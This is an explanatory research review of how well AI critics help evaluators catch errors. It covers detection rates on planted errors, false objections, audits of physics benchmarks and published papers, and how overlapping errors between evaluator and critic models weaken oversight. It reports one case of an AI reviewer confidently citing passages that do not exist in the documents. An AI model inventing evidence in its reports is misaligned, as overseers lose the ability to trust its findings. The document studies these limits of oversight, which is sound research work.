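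Omissions are probably harder to find because the text contains no wrong sentence to object to. A critic has to know what a complete paper would include and notice what is missing. Many critics also quote a passage and comment on it, which suits mistakes better than gaps. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model's critiques did concern missing information, but the model could compare the summary with the full passage. Access to the original may not always be enough, since Litvak cites an earlier test in which models were bad at finding deletions even when they had both versions of a document.

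In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors of varying type and severity into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models under test. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a conflict between methods and results. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant numerical error might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. The best two of the twelve systems they compared were GPT-5.5 with a long set of instructions and their own reviewer, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools for checking claims. The table gives the percentage of errors that each detected.

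| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7 | 18.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Numbers | 80.0 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Mathematics | 73.8 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 91.1 |
| General | 82.2 | 72.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| All | 70.6 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

The difference on astrophysics citations is large because Skepthical always retrieves and reads the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could also have downloaded them but never did. In machine learning, retrieval made little difference, probably because the models already knew the literature.

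Instructions also affected how many errors critics found. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Claude Code in one sentence to write a referee report, it ran no calculations and detected 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and detected 61.0%. Given the one-sentence request, three leading models without tools detected between 11.9% and 60.5% of the errors in the same papers. Developers therefore cannot assume that a critic will use all its abilities, or that a capable model is a good critic by default.

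Detection was much lower in an older test that removed easy errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro alter machine-learning papers to undermine one of each paper's main claims. They discarded any error that a fresh copy of the same model found or rated too easy, which left 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. The final test had 713 altered papers with one error each, and a critic could name up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5, the best of the five critics, included the right passage in 39.1% of cases. The top suggestion was right only 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the critic.

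This filter makes *FLAWS* more relevant to blind spots than its low scores suggest, because each remaining error is one that a model had already looked for and missed. When Gemini looked again for the errors it had planted, it found 23.4% of them within ten suggestions, while GPT-5 found 44.0%. A stronger, different critic can find a good share of what one model overlooks. For the errors that GPT-5 had planted and missed, the best other critic, DeepSeek Reasoner, found 28.3%, slightly fewer than the 30.9% that GPT-5 found on its second attempt. The comparison is imperfect because the second attempt used a different document format and a more lenient scoring rule.

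The range from 39% to 81% for the best systems partly reflects newer models and better instructions, but also how hard the researchers tried to exclude easy errors. None of these figures can serve as a general value of d. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not wrong, so a perfect critic would have scored below 100%.

### Objections to sound work

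A critic could achieve a high detection rate by objecting to everything. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the planted errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, about seven for each error it caught. The eleven systems on his leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, so an evaluator who pooled them would have had hundreds to sort through for each paper. Litvak did not check whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. Some probably identified real faults in the original papers, and many must have repeated one another.

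Zubeldia and colleagues measured false objections by having the systems review unaltered copies of the papers. They set aside vague or debatable comments, then used AI judges and calculation tools to check the rest. Skepthical's objections were clearly false 2.8% of the time on astrophysics papers and 4.0% on machine-learning papers. Most systems stayed below 10%, but the three models with long instructions had rates of 11.5% to 22.7% on machine-learning papers. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to identify false mathematical objections, and this may have favoured Skepthical.

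These percentages are shares of objections, whereas f in the first section's formula is the share of correct labels that receive a false objection. Three of Skepthical's 106 objections (2.8%) were false, but if each concerned a different paper, they affected three of the 15 papers, or 20%. With long instructions, GPT-5.5 made nine false objections to the 15 machine-learning papers, so up to 60% of those papers may have received one. An evaluator who rejected a paper after any single objection would make many mistakes even if the critic's objections were usually sound.

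Nguyen and colleagues collected votes from people who used a review system on papers of their choice. Users disliked 283 comments, of which an AI judge classified 109 as false objections and 63 as correct points that the user had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the counts don't establish how often the system objects falsely or users dismiss correct points, but people do seem to reject some sound criticism along with the unsound.

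Some false objections are easy to catch because they quote text that isn't in the document. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd phrases in academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model confidently reported a "telepathic squirrel" and other absurdities that appeared in none of the documents. Parekh and colleagues recommend giving the model fewer documents at a time and using a program to check every reported passage against the text. The check would remove invented quotations, but not false objections to real sentences.

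### Planted errors and confident errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model inserted contradictions into papers. Every review system did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, possibly because unnatural wording in the generated text makes the errors easier to spot. Nguyen and colleagues worry that models asked to create errors may produce kinds that other models easily detect. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. He planted errors evenly across his categories, so if omissions are more common in real papers than in his test, his detection rates are too high.

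But in the CriticGPT experiments, the inserted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find. The natural bugs came from answers in which a rater had already noticed a problem, so people could catch them. This selection affects any test that uses natural errors, because somebody must find an error before it can be included. Audits of published work and trusted answer keys, the subject of the next section, partly avoid this problem by looking for errors that earlier checks missed.

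The larger gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how confident evaluators were. In the tests on research papers, the researchers put the errors into finished papers, so no evaluator had accepted those errors. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues did measure what people missed, but in the planted-error tests they did not report how certain those people were that nothing was wrong. A reviewer who misses a bug after 50 minutes may be sure that the code works, or may have run out of ideas. The recheck of "flawless" answers described in the first section comes closer to addressing this gap.

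A critic with a high average detection rate may still miss most of the errors that an evaluator is confident about. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 errors and is confident about 40 of them, roughly the proportion that GPT-6 showed on one benchmark in the first section. If a critic finds 70 of the 100, those could include all 40 confident errors, or only ten of them if the critic also found the other 60. The detection rate for confident errors could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Researchers can measure this rate only if they record the evaluator's verdict and confidence before the critic begins, and report detection separately at each level of confidence.

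## What audits of trusted answer keys and published work found

Errors in published work resemble confident errors more closely than planted errors do, because the authors accepted them and nobody marked them for a second look. Some are in the answer keys of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A wrong entry in a key causes the grader to mark correct answers wrong. Several groups have recently used AI models to challenge answer keys and published papers, then relied on experts or a proof-checking program to judge whether the challenges were correct.

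None of these groups measured how confident the original authors were. Publication is only a rough sign of confidence, since authors may publish an answer they have some doubts about or haven't thought hard about.

### Six physics benchmarks

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six physics benchmarks because frontier models' low scores did not match physicists' experience of working with the models. Three (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) draw mainly on public exercises and examinations. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt.

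For four of the benchmarks, the researchers reviewed only questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The graders accepted an answer to 252 of the 502 questions and rejected every answer to the other 250.

Physics PhD students then reviewed these 250 cases. For each one, they saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review by an AI system. They decided whether the model's answer was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution was faulty.

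| Benchmark | Cases reviewed | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

In the three sets from public sources, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. Another 91 were grader errors, in which the key was right but the grader marked a correct answer wrong. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are the same quantity, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit. A better grader would fix such cases, and they are not evidence about whether experts hold mistaken beliefs. In the remaining 57 cases, or 38% of the 152, the model's disagreement exposed a fault in the question or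 key.

How often a rejected answer exposes a faulty question or key therefore depends on the grader. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare answers, and only 30% of the rejections on those two benchmarks exposed a fault. UGPhysics and HLE-Physics use a language model to recognise equivalent answers, and 87% of their rejections did.

The 143 faulty items include both incomplete questions and wrong answers, though Ansari and colleagues do not report how many there are of each. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or timing data. The key gives 33 nanoseconds, while the model replied that the question could not be answered. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars has a wrong answer. It asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither can be negative, because a cosine is never greater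 than 1, yet the key gives the ratio as −√2. The question's author had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last step, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. If a critic had pointed out the impossible sign, the author could have checked it in seconds.

Two reviewers judged 196 of the cases and chose different causes in 56 of them (29%), so a third review decided those. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the key or the grader. In 22 of the 196 cases (11%), one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. The AI system's preliminary review may have influenced both reviewers in the same direction.

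For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, regardless of the model's answer. They were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which should have made them less likely to be misled by its mistakes. They also repaired faulty questions where they could, while the other audits only excluded such questions.

- In CMT-Benchmark, they found faults in 30 of 50 questions, repaired 29 and excluded one.
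- In CritPt, they reviewed 56 of 70 questions, found faults in 21, repaired 19 and excluded two. They had no access to the official solutions, so they derived their own.
- In HLE-Physics, the researchers excluded all 86 faulty questions and repaired none.

Many of the faults were missing assumptions. One CritPt question asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common spin conventions applies, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions.

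After the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark and from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics. The HLE-Physics increase is weaker evidence of mistakes in the answer key, because dropping 86 questions that the model had failed would have raised its score even if the key had been correct.

### Authors who reconsidered their own labels

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research-level problems from theoretical physicists and gave them to several AI agents. At first the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts who had written the solutions to these problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own work. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

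These experts changed their labels after a model disagreed with them, which is what advocates of critique hope for. But the solutions were unpublished, and Chandra and colleagues do not say how many of them the experts corrected or how sure the experts had been. The problems also had definite numerical answers, so the experts could redo the calculation and find the mistake.

Without web access, the same agent, Astra, also wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible. An evaluator therefore cannot accept every claim that a question is unanswerable, even though the model that said this about the time-of-flight question was right.

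Disputes over image labels have been more evenly split. ImageNet is a photograph collection long used to test image recognition, mostly with labels from 2012. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel its 50,000-image validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also describe an earlier study in which the team asked annotators to recheck difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators admitted a mistake or adopted the model's label in about half of these cases. They kept their own label in the other half, correctly according to Volkov and colleagues.

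If so, annotators who always deferred to GPT-4o would have made many of their labels worse. The share of mistakes among the disputed labels is uncertain because the annotators were judging their own work. An image can also have several correct labels, so an annotator who added the model's label was not always correcting an error.

Some disputes need outside evidence. One photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. Looking at the photograph for longer would probably not have settled which snake it showed, but a reverse image search traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, confirming that it was a sidewinder.

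### Errors on which the model and the key agree

An audit that examines only disagreements between a model and the answer key cannot find errors that both share. On the four physics benchmarks for which the researchers reviewed only rejected answers, nobody checked the 252 questions where the grader had accepted an answer.

The results for CMT-Benchmark give an idea of how much an audit can miss if it covers only the questions a model failed, because specialists checked all 50 questions and found faults in 30. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol gave at least one accepted answer in four attempts on 36 questions and none on the other 14. An audit of only those 14 would have missed at least 16 faulty questions. It would probably have missed fewer wrong reference answers, since some faults were missing assumptions that did not change the answer.

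A critic that reads the solution can find errors without relying on a disagreement between final answers. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) used the theory problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad to test AI. While preparing the test, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the problem statements and official solutions. It found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed. They could find no earlier public mention of any of them.

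### Attacking published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a critic of this kind on 2,500 papers that peer reviewers had accepted for two leading AI conferences and a journal. The critic examined every paper, whether or not anyone had doubts about it. One copy of GPT-5 searched the paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and contradictory numbers. A second copy rechecked each reported mistake and discarded those it considered unfounded. The check cost less than $0.50 per paper.

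The system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so a report alone did little to distinguish a bad paper from a good one. To find out how often the reports were right, Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which the system had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, divided them among themselves, and checked all 316 reported mistakes. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The other 53 were false objections, nearly one per paper.

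The researchers judged their own system and chose papers that appeared to have a serious mistake, so the figure might differ for independent judges or typical papers. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes (27% of all reports) substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter how readers interpret it or seriously confuse them. Most of the other reports identified real but minor mistakes, such as a table that lists 1,000 steps where the text has 500. The system also misses many mistakes. In a separate test, it caught only 60% of those the researchers had planted.

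Some of the substantive mistakes look like confident errors. A 2023 paper claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, which is false in general. Being positive semidefinite is roughly the matrix equivalent of a number being zero or more, and the product of two such numbers is always zero or more. The authors used a familiar rule where it does not hold, like the grader in the first section who misapplied a rule about prime numbers. In a 2020 paper, an invalid step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

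Many of the false objections came from the way the system read the documents. In one paper, the text-recognition software dropped a square root sign, so the system read a correct error rate of 1/√n as 1/n and objected. A person with the original paper can dismiss this at once. Another paper used the letter Z for a set of probabilities, which is unusual, and the system objected that Z could not mean that, even though the paper defined it. An evaluator needs to know a little more to reject that objection.

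Human red-team reviewers have also critiqued finished work, although on a much smaller scale. In 2020, the psychologist Nicholas Coles had a team of critics review a study he had already carried out. *Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020) states that each of five reviewers would receive $200 and that the organisers would give $100 to charity for every new critical problem, up to $2,000. The organisers had decided against offering the reviewers co-authorship, because a co-author has a reason not to raise a criticism that would make the paper unpublishable.

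The reviewers had three weeks and full access to the study's materials, data and code. They submitted 107 error reports, according to Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*. A neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, read the reports and the study authors' replies, and upheld 18 unique issues. The other 89 reports were not necessarily false, because several reviewers could report the same problem and some reports concerned trivial matters. According to the blog of Trial and Error, the study's author then decided not to submit the paper and ran more experiments, because the team had raised issues he had not considered.

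The case shows that outside critics can find serious problems in a study that its author thought was finished. But it is a single study, and Coles had invited the criticism and was willing to admit mistakes. An author who had not asked for a review might have resisted more.

A later programme, ERROR, pays reviewers to check the code, statistics and citations of published psychology papers. It selects highly cited papers, whether or not anyone suspects a mistake in them. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that ERROR's organisers planned 100 reviews over four years.

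### Errors exposed by formal proof

In mathematics, a computer program can sometimes settle a dispute that would otherwise need an expert. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Company staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

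Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents followed the original published proof, so the project also served as an audit. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the errors the project exposed as minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that an author forgot to state. But in 34 places, the project had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way.

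The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The 1986 proof relies on a false assertion, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom found counterexamples to the assertion and proved the theorem another way. The theorem and the classification are true, but mathematicians had relied on a faulty proof for 40 years.

An audit based on disagreement would have missed this error, because a model's answer would have matched the mathematicians' view that the theorem is true. As with the faulty proof about 12 in the first section, the conclusion is correct, and only a check of the individual steps can reveal the problem. Lean checks each step whether or not anyone doubts it, and the result does not depend on how familiar or persuasive the argument is. A failed step does not show, however, whether the mathematician made a mistake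 or the translator left something out. Counterexamples were needed to show that the published assertion itself was false.

Formal checking also works only for claims that someone can state precisely in Lean. That covers much of mathematics, but not whether an essay is persuasive or a medical answer is safe. Even in mathematics, many new results come without a formal proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

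Xena also advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Lean can verify that a proof supports the formal statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. If it doesn't, Lean may correctly accept a proof of something else.

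## Errors that the critic shares with the evaluator

A critic can object only to what it recognises as wrong. Suppose the critic reading the faulty proof about 12 makes the same mistake as the grader and applies a rule about divisors that holds only for primes. It then accepts the step from m × m to m and reports no flaw. The grader, already 97% sure that the proof was correct, now seems to have a second opinion in its favour. This is a *false agreement*, in which an evaluator and a critic accept the same false claim.

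The more of the evaluator's errors a critic shares, the less reassurance its silence should give. Suppose an evaluator passes 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, 50 of them are wrong, and the critic never objects to a right answer. If the critic shares 5% of the evaluator's errors, it leaves two or three wrong answers among the 950 or so that it accepts, an error rate of 0.3%. If it shares half of them, it leaves 25, an error rate of 2.6%. The critic accepts almost all the answers in both cases. In the second case, an evaluator that wrongly assumes the critic's mistakes are independent of its own would underestimate the remaining errors about tenfold.

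### How often both accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the false-agreement rate depends on only three numbers. Among false claims, let p₁ be the share that the evaluator accepts and p₂ the share that the critic accepts. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the evaluator accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ likewise for the critic. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average over false claims is the false-agreement rate, FA.

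The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent. The rest comes from the evaluator and critic tending to fail on the same claims. FA cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

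Suppose the evaluator accepts 10% of false claims and the critic accepts 5%.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | False agreement, as a share of false claims | Share of the evaluator's errors that the critic also makes | Most that the critic can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is an upper limit on d, the share of errors that the critic raises. In the first section's example of GPT-6's confident labels, a critic had to get the evaluator to correct 83% of the errors to break even. A critic that shares 21% of the errors can raise at most 79% of them, so it would fall short even if the evaluator accepted every sound critique.

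A critic whose errors are more independent of the evaluator's can still be the worse choice. If a developer replaced the critic in the middle row with one that accepts 10% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.15 with the evaluator's, the shared portion would rise from 21% to 23.5%.

### A check that needs no answer key

To use the formula, a developer has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works without this knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same one, and a program can detect this without checking which claim is true. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

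Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false in each pair, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and a consistency check detects the contradiction. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. Analyzing the verdicts alone cannot reveal these four errors, because the models could have given the same answers if the other claim in each pair had been true.

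The check is therefore weakest on errors that a model makes consistently, and many confident errors are probably of this kind. A grader who has forgotten the condition about primes would accept the claim that 12 must divide m whenever it divides m² and reject the claim that 12 can divide m² without dividing m.

In tests on 15 models, the check exposed much of the false agreement in the models' yes-or-no answers, partly because the models said "yes" too readily. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check could certify a lower bound of only 2% to 11%. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

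### How far models' errors overlap

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, in which researchers count how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On such questions, a critic that compares its answer with the evaluator's would flag the error only if the two answers differed, and the correction it proposed would also be wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using results from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong,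 although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 80% of the questions, however different their mistakes. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

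similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The similarity measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

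Shared errors can become less common even as the correlation between models' errors rises, because more accurate models make fewer errors. In an invented example, two models each accept 20% of false claims with a correlation of 0.2, and their successors each accept 5% with a correlation of 0.5. The share of false claims that both models accept falls from 7.2% to 2.6%, but the share of the evaluator's errors that the critic also makes rises from 36% to 53%. Critics could therefore become less useful on the errors that remain, even as evaluators improve.

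These two studies used models that are now old, and neither looked specifically at confident errors. Ding (2026) did in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using somewhat newer models and graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding asked each model the same question many times and counted an answer as confident if the model gave it in at least 80% of attempts. Ding also compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, it was usually one that each gave consistently.

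Image questions show a similar overlap. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared three vision-language models on 1,500 four-option questions. The table compares the results with those expected if the models' wrong choices were unrelated.

| Source | Models compared | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
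| Kim and colleagues | 71 models on Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models on Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | Three image-reading models | 64–74% | 26–27% |

Ding's samples are small, and the result for Opus could easily be due to chance. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. All four models in his comparison got the same six questions wrong, and on one of these every model chose D where the key had B. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions on which every readable answer gave the same option but the key listed a different one. They treat these as candidates for human review, because the models' agreement doesn't establish whether the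 key is wrong or the models share a mistake.

Asking the same model again in different words may not help much either. In the main part of Ding's study, 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts for models in the GPT-4.1 family. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, though on average only two or three students tried each question.

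Shared errors also distort a model's labels when it acts as a judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it matches the judge's own. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the large Llama model 51%.

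The overlap extends to models built for different purposes. As the first section described, general language models repeated almost all of a fast judge's most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that this happened even when the language models reasoned at greater length and were told not to read negation and scope too literally, a known weakness of the judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot show which are responsible.

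### Critics from a different model family

Developers often choose a critic from another company or model family, hoping it will make different mistakes than the evaluator. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used two kinds of *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

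With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This rise came from two models that were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, because each was the only model in its family. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% both within and across families.

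The formula shows that a lower correlation helped little because about half of the false agreement was chance overlap, p₁p₂, which depends only on accuracy. A moderate fall in correlation reduced the other half by about one percentage point at most. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by measuring the overlap between a particular evaluator and critic than by checking who made them.

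Accuracy made a larger difference. When the researchers replaced the models' yes-or-no answers with the first kind of probe, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of that drop came from chance overlap, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

These tests used fixed claims and one-word verdicts, with reasoning switched off in the models that had it. A critic that works through an argument step by step may share fewer errors than these figures suggest. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's text.

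### What disagreement can reveal

Two papers from earlier in 2026 give more encouraging results. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then measured how improbable the answer was according to a second model that read it. Their score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model gave to each word or word fragment. A one-word answer scores 2 if its probability is 0.5 and 100 if its probability is 0.01.

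The researchers tested how well this score separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result averaged 0.73 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. In one pair of models, when only the answering model was wrong, the score was about nine times as high as in the other cases, while that model's own uncertainty hardly changed. The second model could therefore detect errors that the first model's own uncertainty did not reveal.

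But the score did not rise in the same way when both models were wrong. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the method scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share. On MMLU, a second model of the same size from a different family worked as well as a much stronger one, but on trivia questions a stronger model helped.

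How the second model checks an answer also matters. On school mathematics problems, asking it directly whether the answer was correct scored 0.60, while having it solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.90. A critic that works out its own answer first may therefore miss fewer errors than one that starts from the answer under review, but it needs more computing time.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) examined the cases in which a model seems surest. They asked five models of similar size the same questions and compared the meanings of the answers. Each model's score was how much its answers differed from the other models' answers, minus how much its own answers differed from one another. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong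 answers had clearly higher scores than right ones.

Some earlier systems consulted a second model only when the first seemed unsure. Hamidieh and colleagues' result suggests that this skips some of the cases where a second model is most useful, which supports using a critic even when the first model seems sure. A measure combining a model's inconsistency and its disagreement with other models also worked better than inconsistency alone for GPT-4o on short factual questions (0.70 against 0.59).

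The method works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ greatly, so disagreement between them is weak evidence that either is wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues also expect the method to underestimate the danger when all the models have similar training data.

These findings are compatible with those on false agreement. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's tests, disagreement exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors, which is useful but leaves more than half unnoticed. Disagreement also provides less information than a critique. It can prompt someone to look again, but it doesn't identify the faulty step, and an evaluator who feels certain may assume the other model is wrong.

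### Reducing the overlap

A more accurate critic shares fewer errors with the evaluator, even if the correlation stays the same. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.25, if the critic accepts 2.5% of false claims instead of 5%, the portion of the evaluator's errors that it shares falls from 21% to 14%. Gorbett and colleagues found that accuracy also mattered when they searched for false claims that two models had both accepted. On the scale described above, a detector trained on such cases scored 0.82, while probes trained only to recognise true claims scored 0.90.

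Giving the critic different evidence from the evaluator's can help where extra skill would not. If both rely on memory for what a cited paper reports, they may misremember it in the same way, but a critic that opens the paper can find the mistake. Skepthical gained its advantage on astrophysics citations this way, and a reverse image search exposed the mislabelled snake in ImageNet.

Running a check can give a critic a verdict that doesn't depend on its own beliefs. A critic that shares the grader's mistaken rule about divisors will approve the proof about 12 no matter how many times it rereads the proof. But if it runs a short program that tests every m from 1 to 100, the program will find the counterexample m = 6. Checking a proof in Lean has the same advantage.

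However, a critic that finds nothing wrong may not run a check. One reviewing agent described earlier had calculation tools but used none until it received detailed instructions. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring certain checks on every answer, such as recalculating each number or testing each general claim on small cases. The critic still has to turn the claim into a test, and if it misreads the claim in the same way as the evaluator, it may test the wrong thing. Tools also do little to catch some omissions, including the ones that every system missed in Litvak's test.

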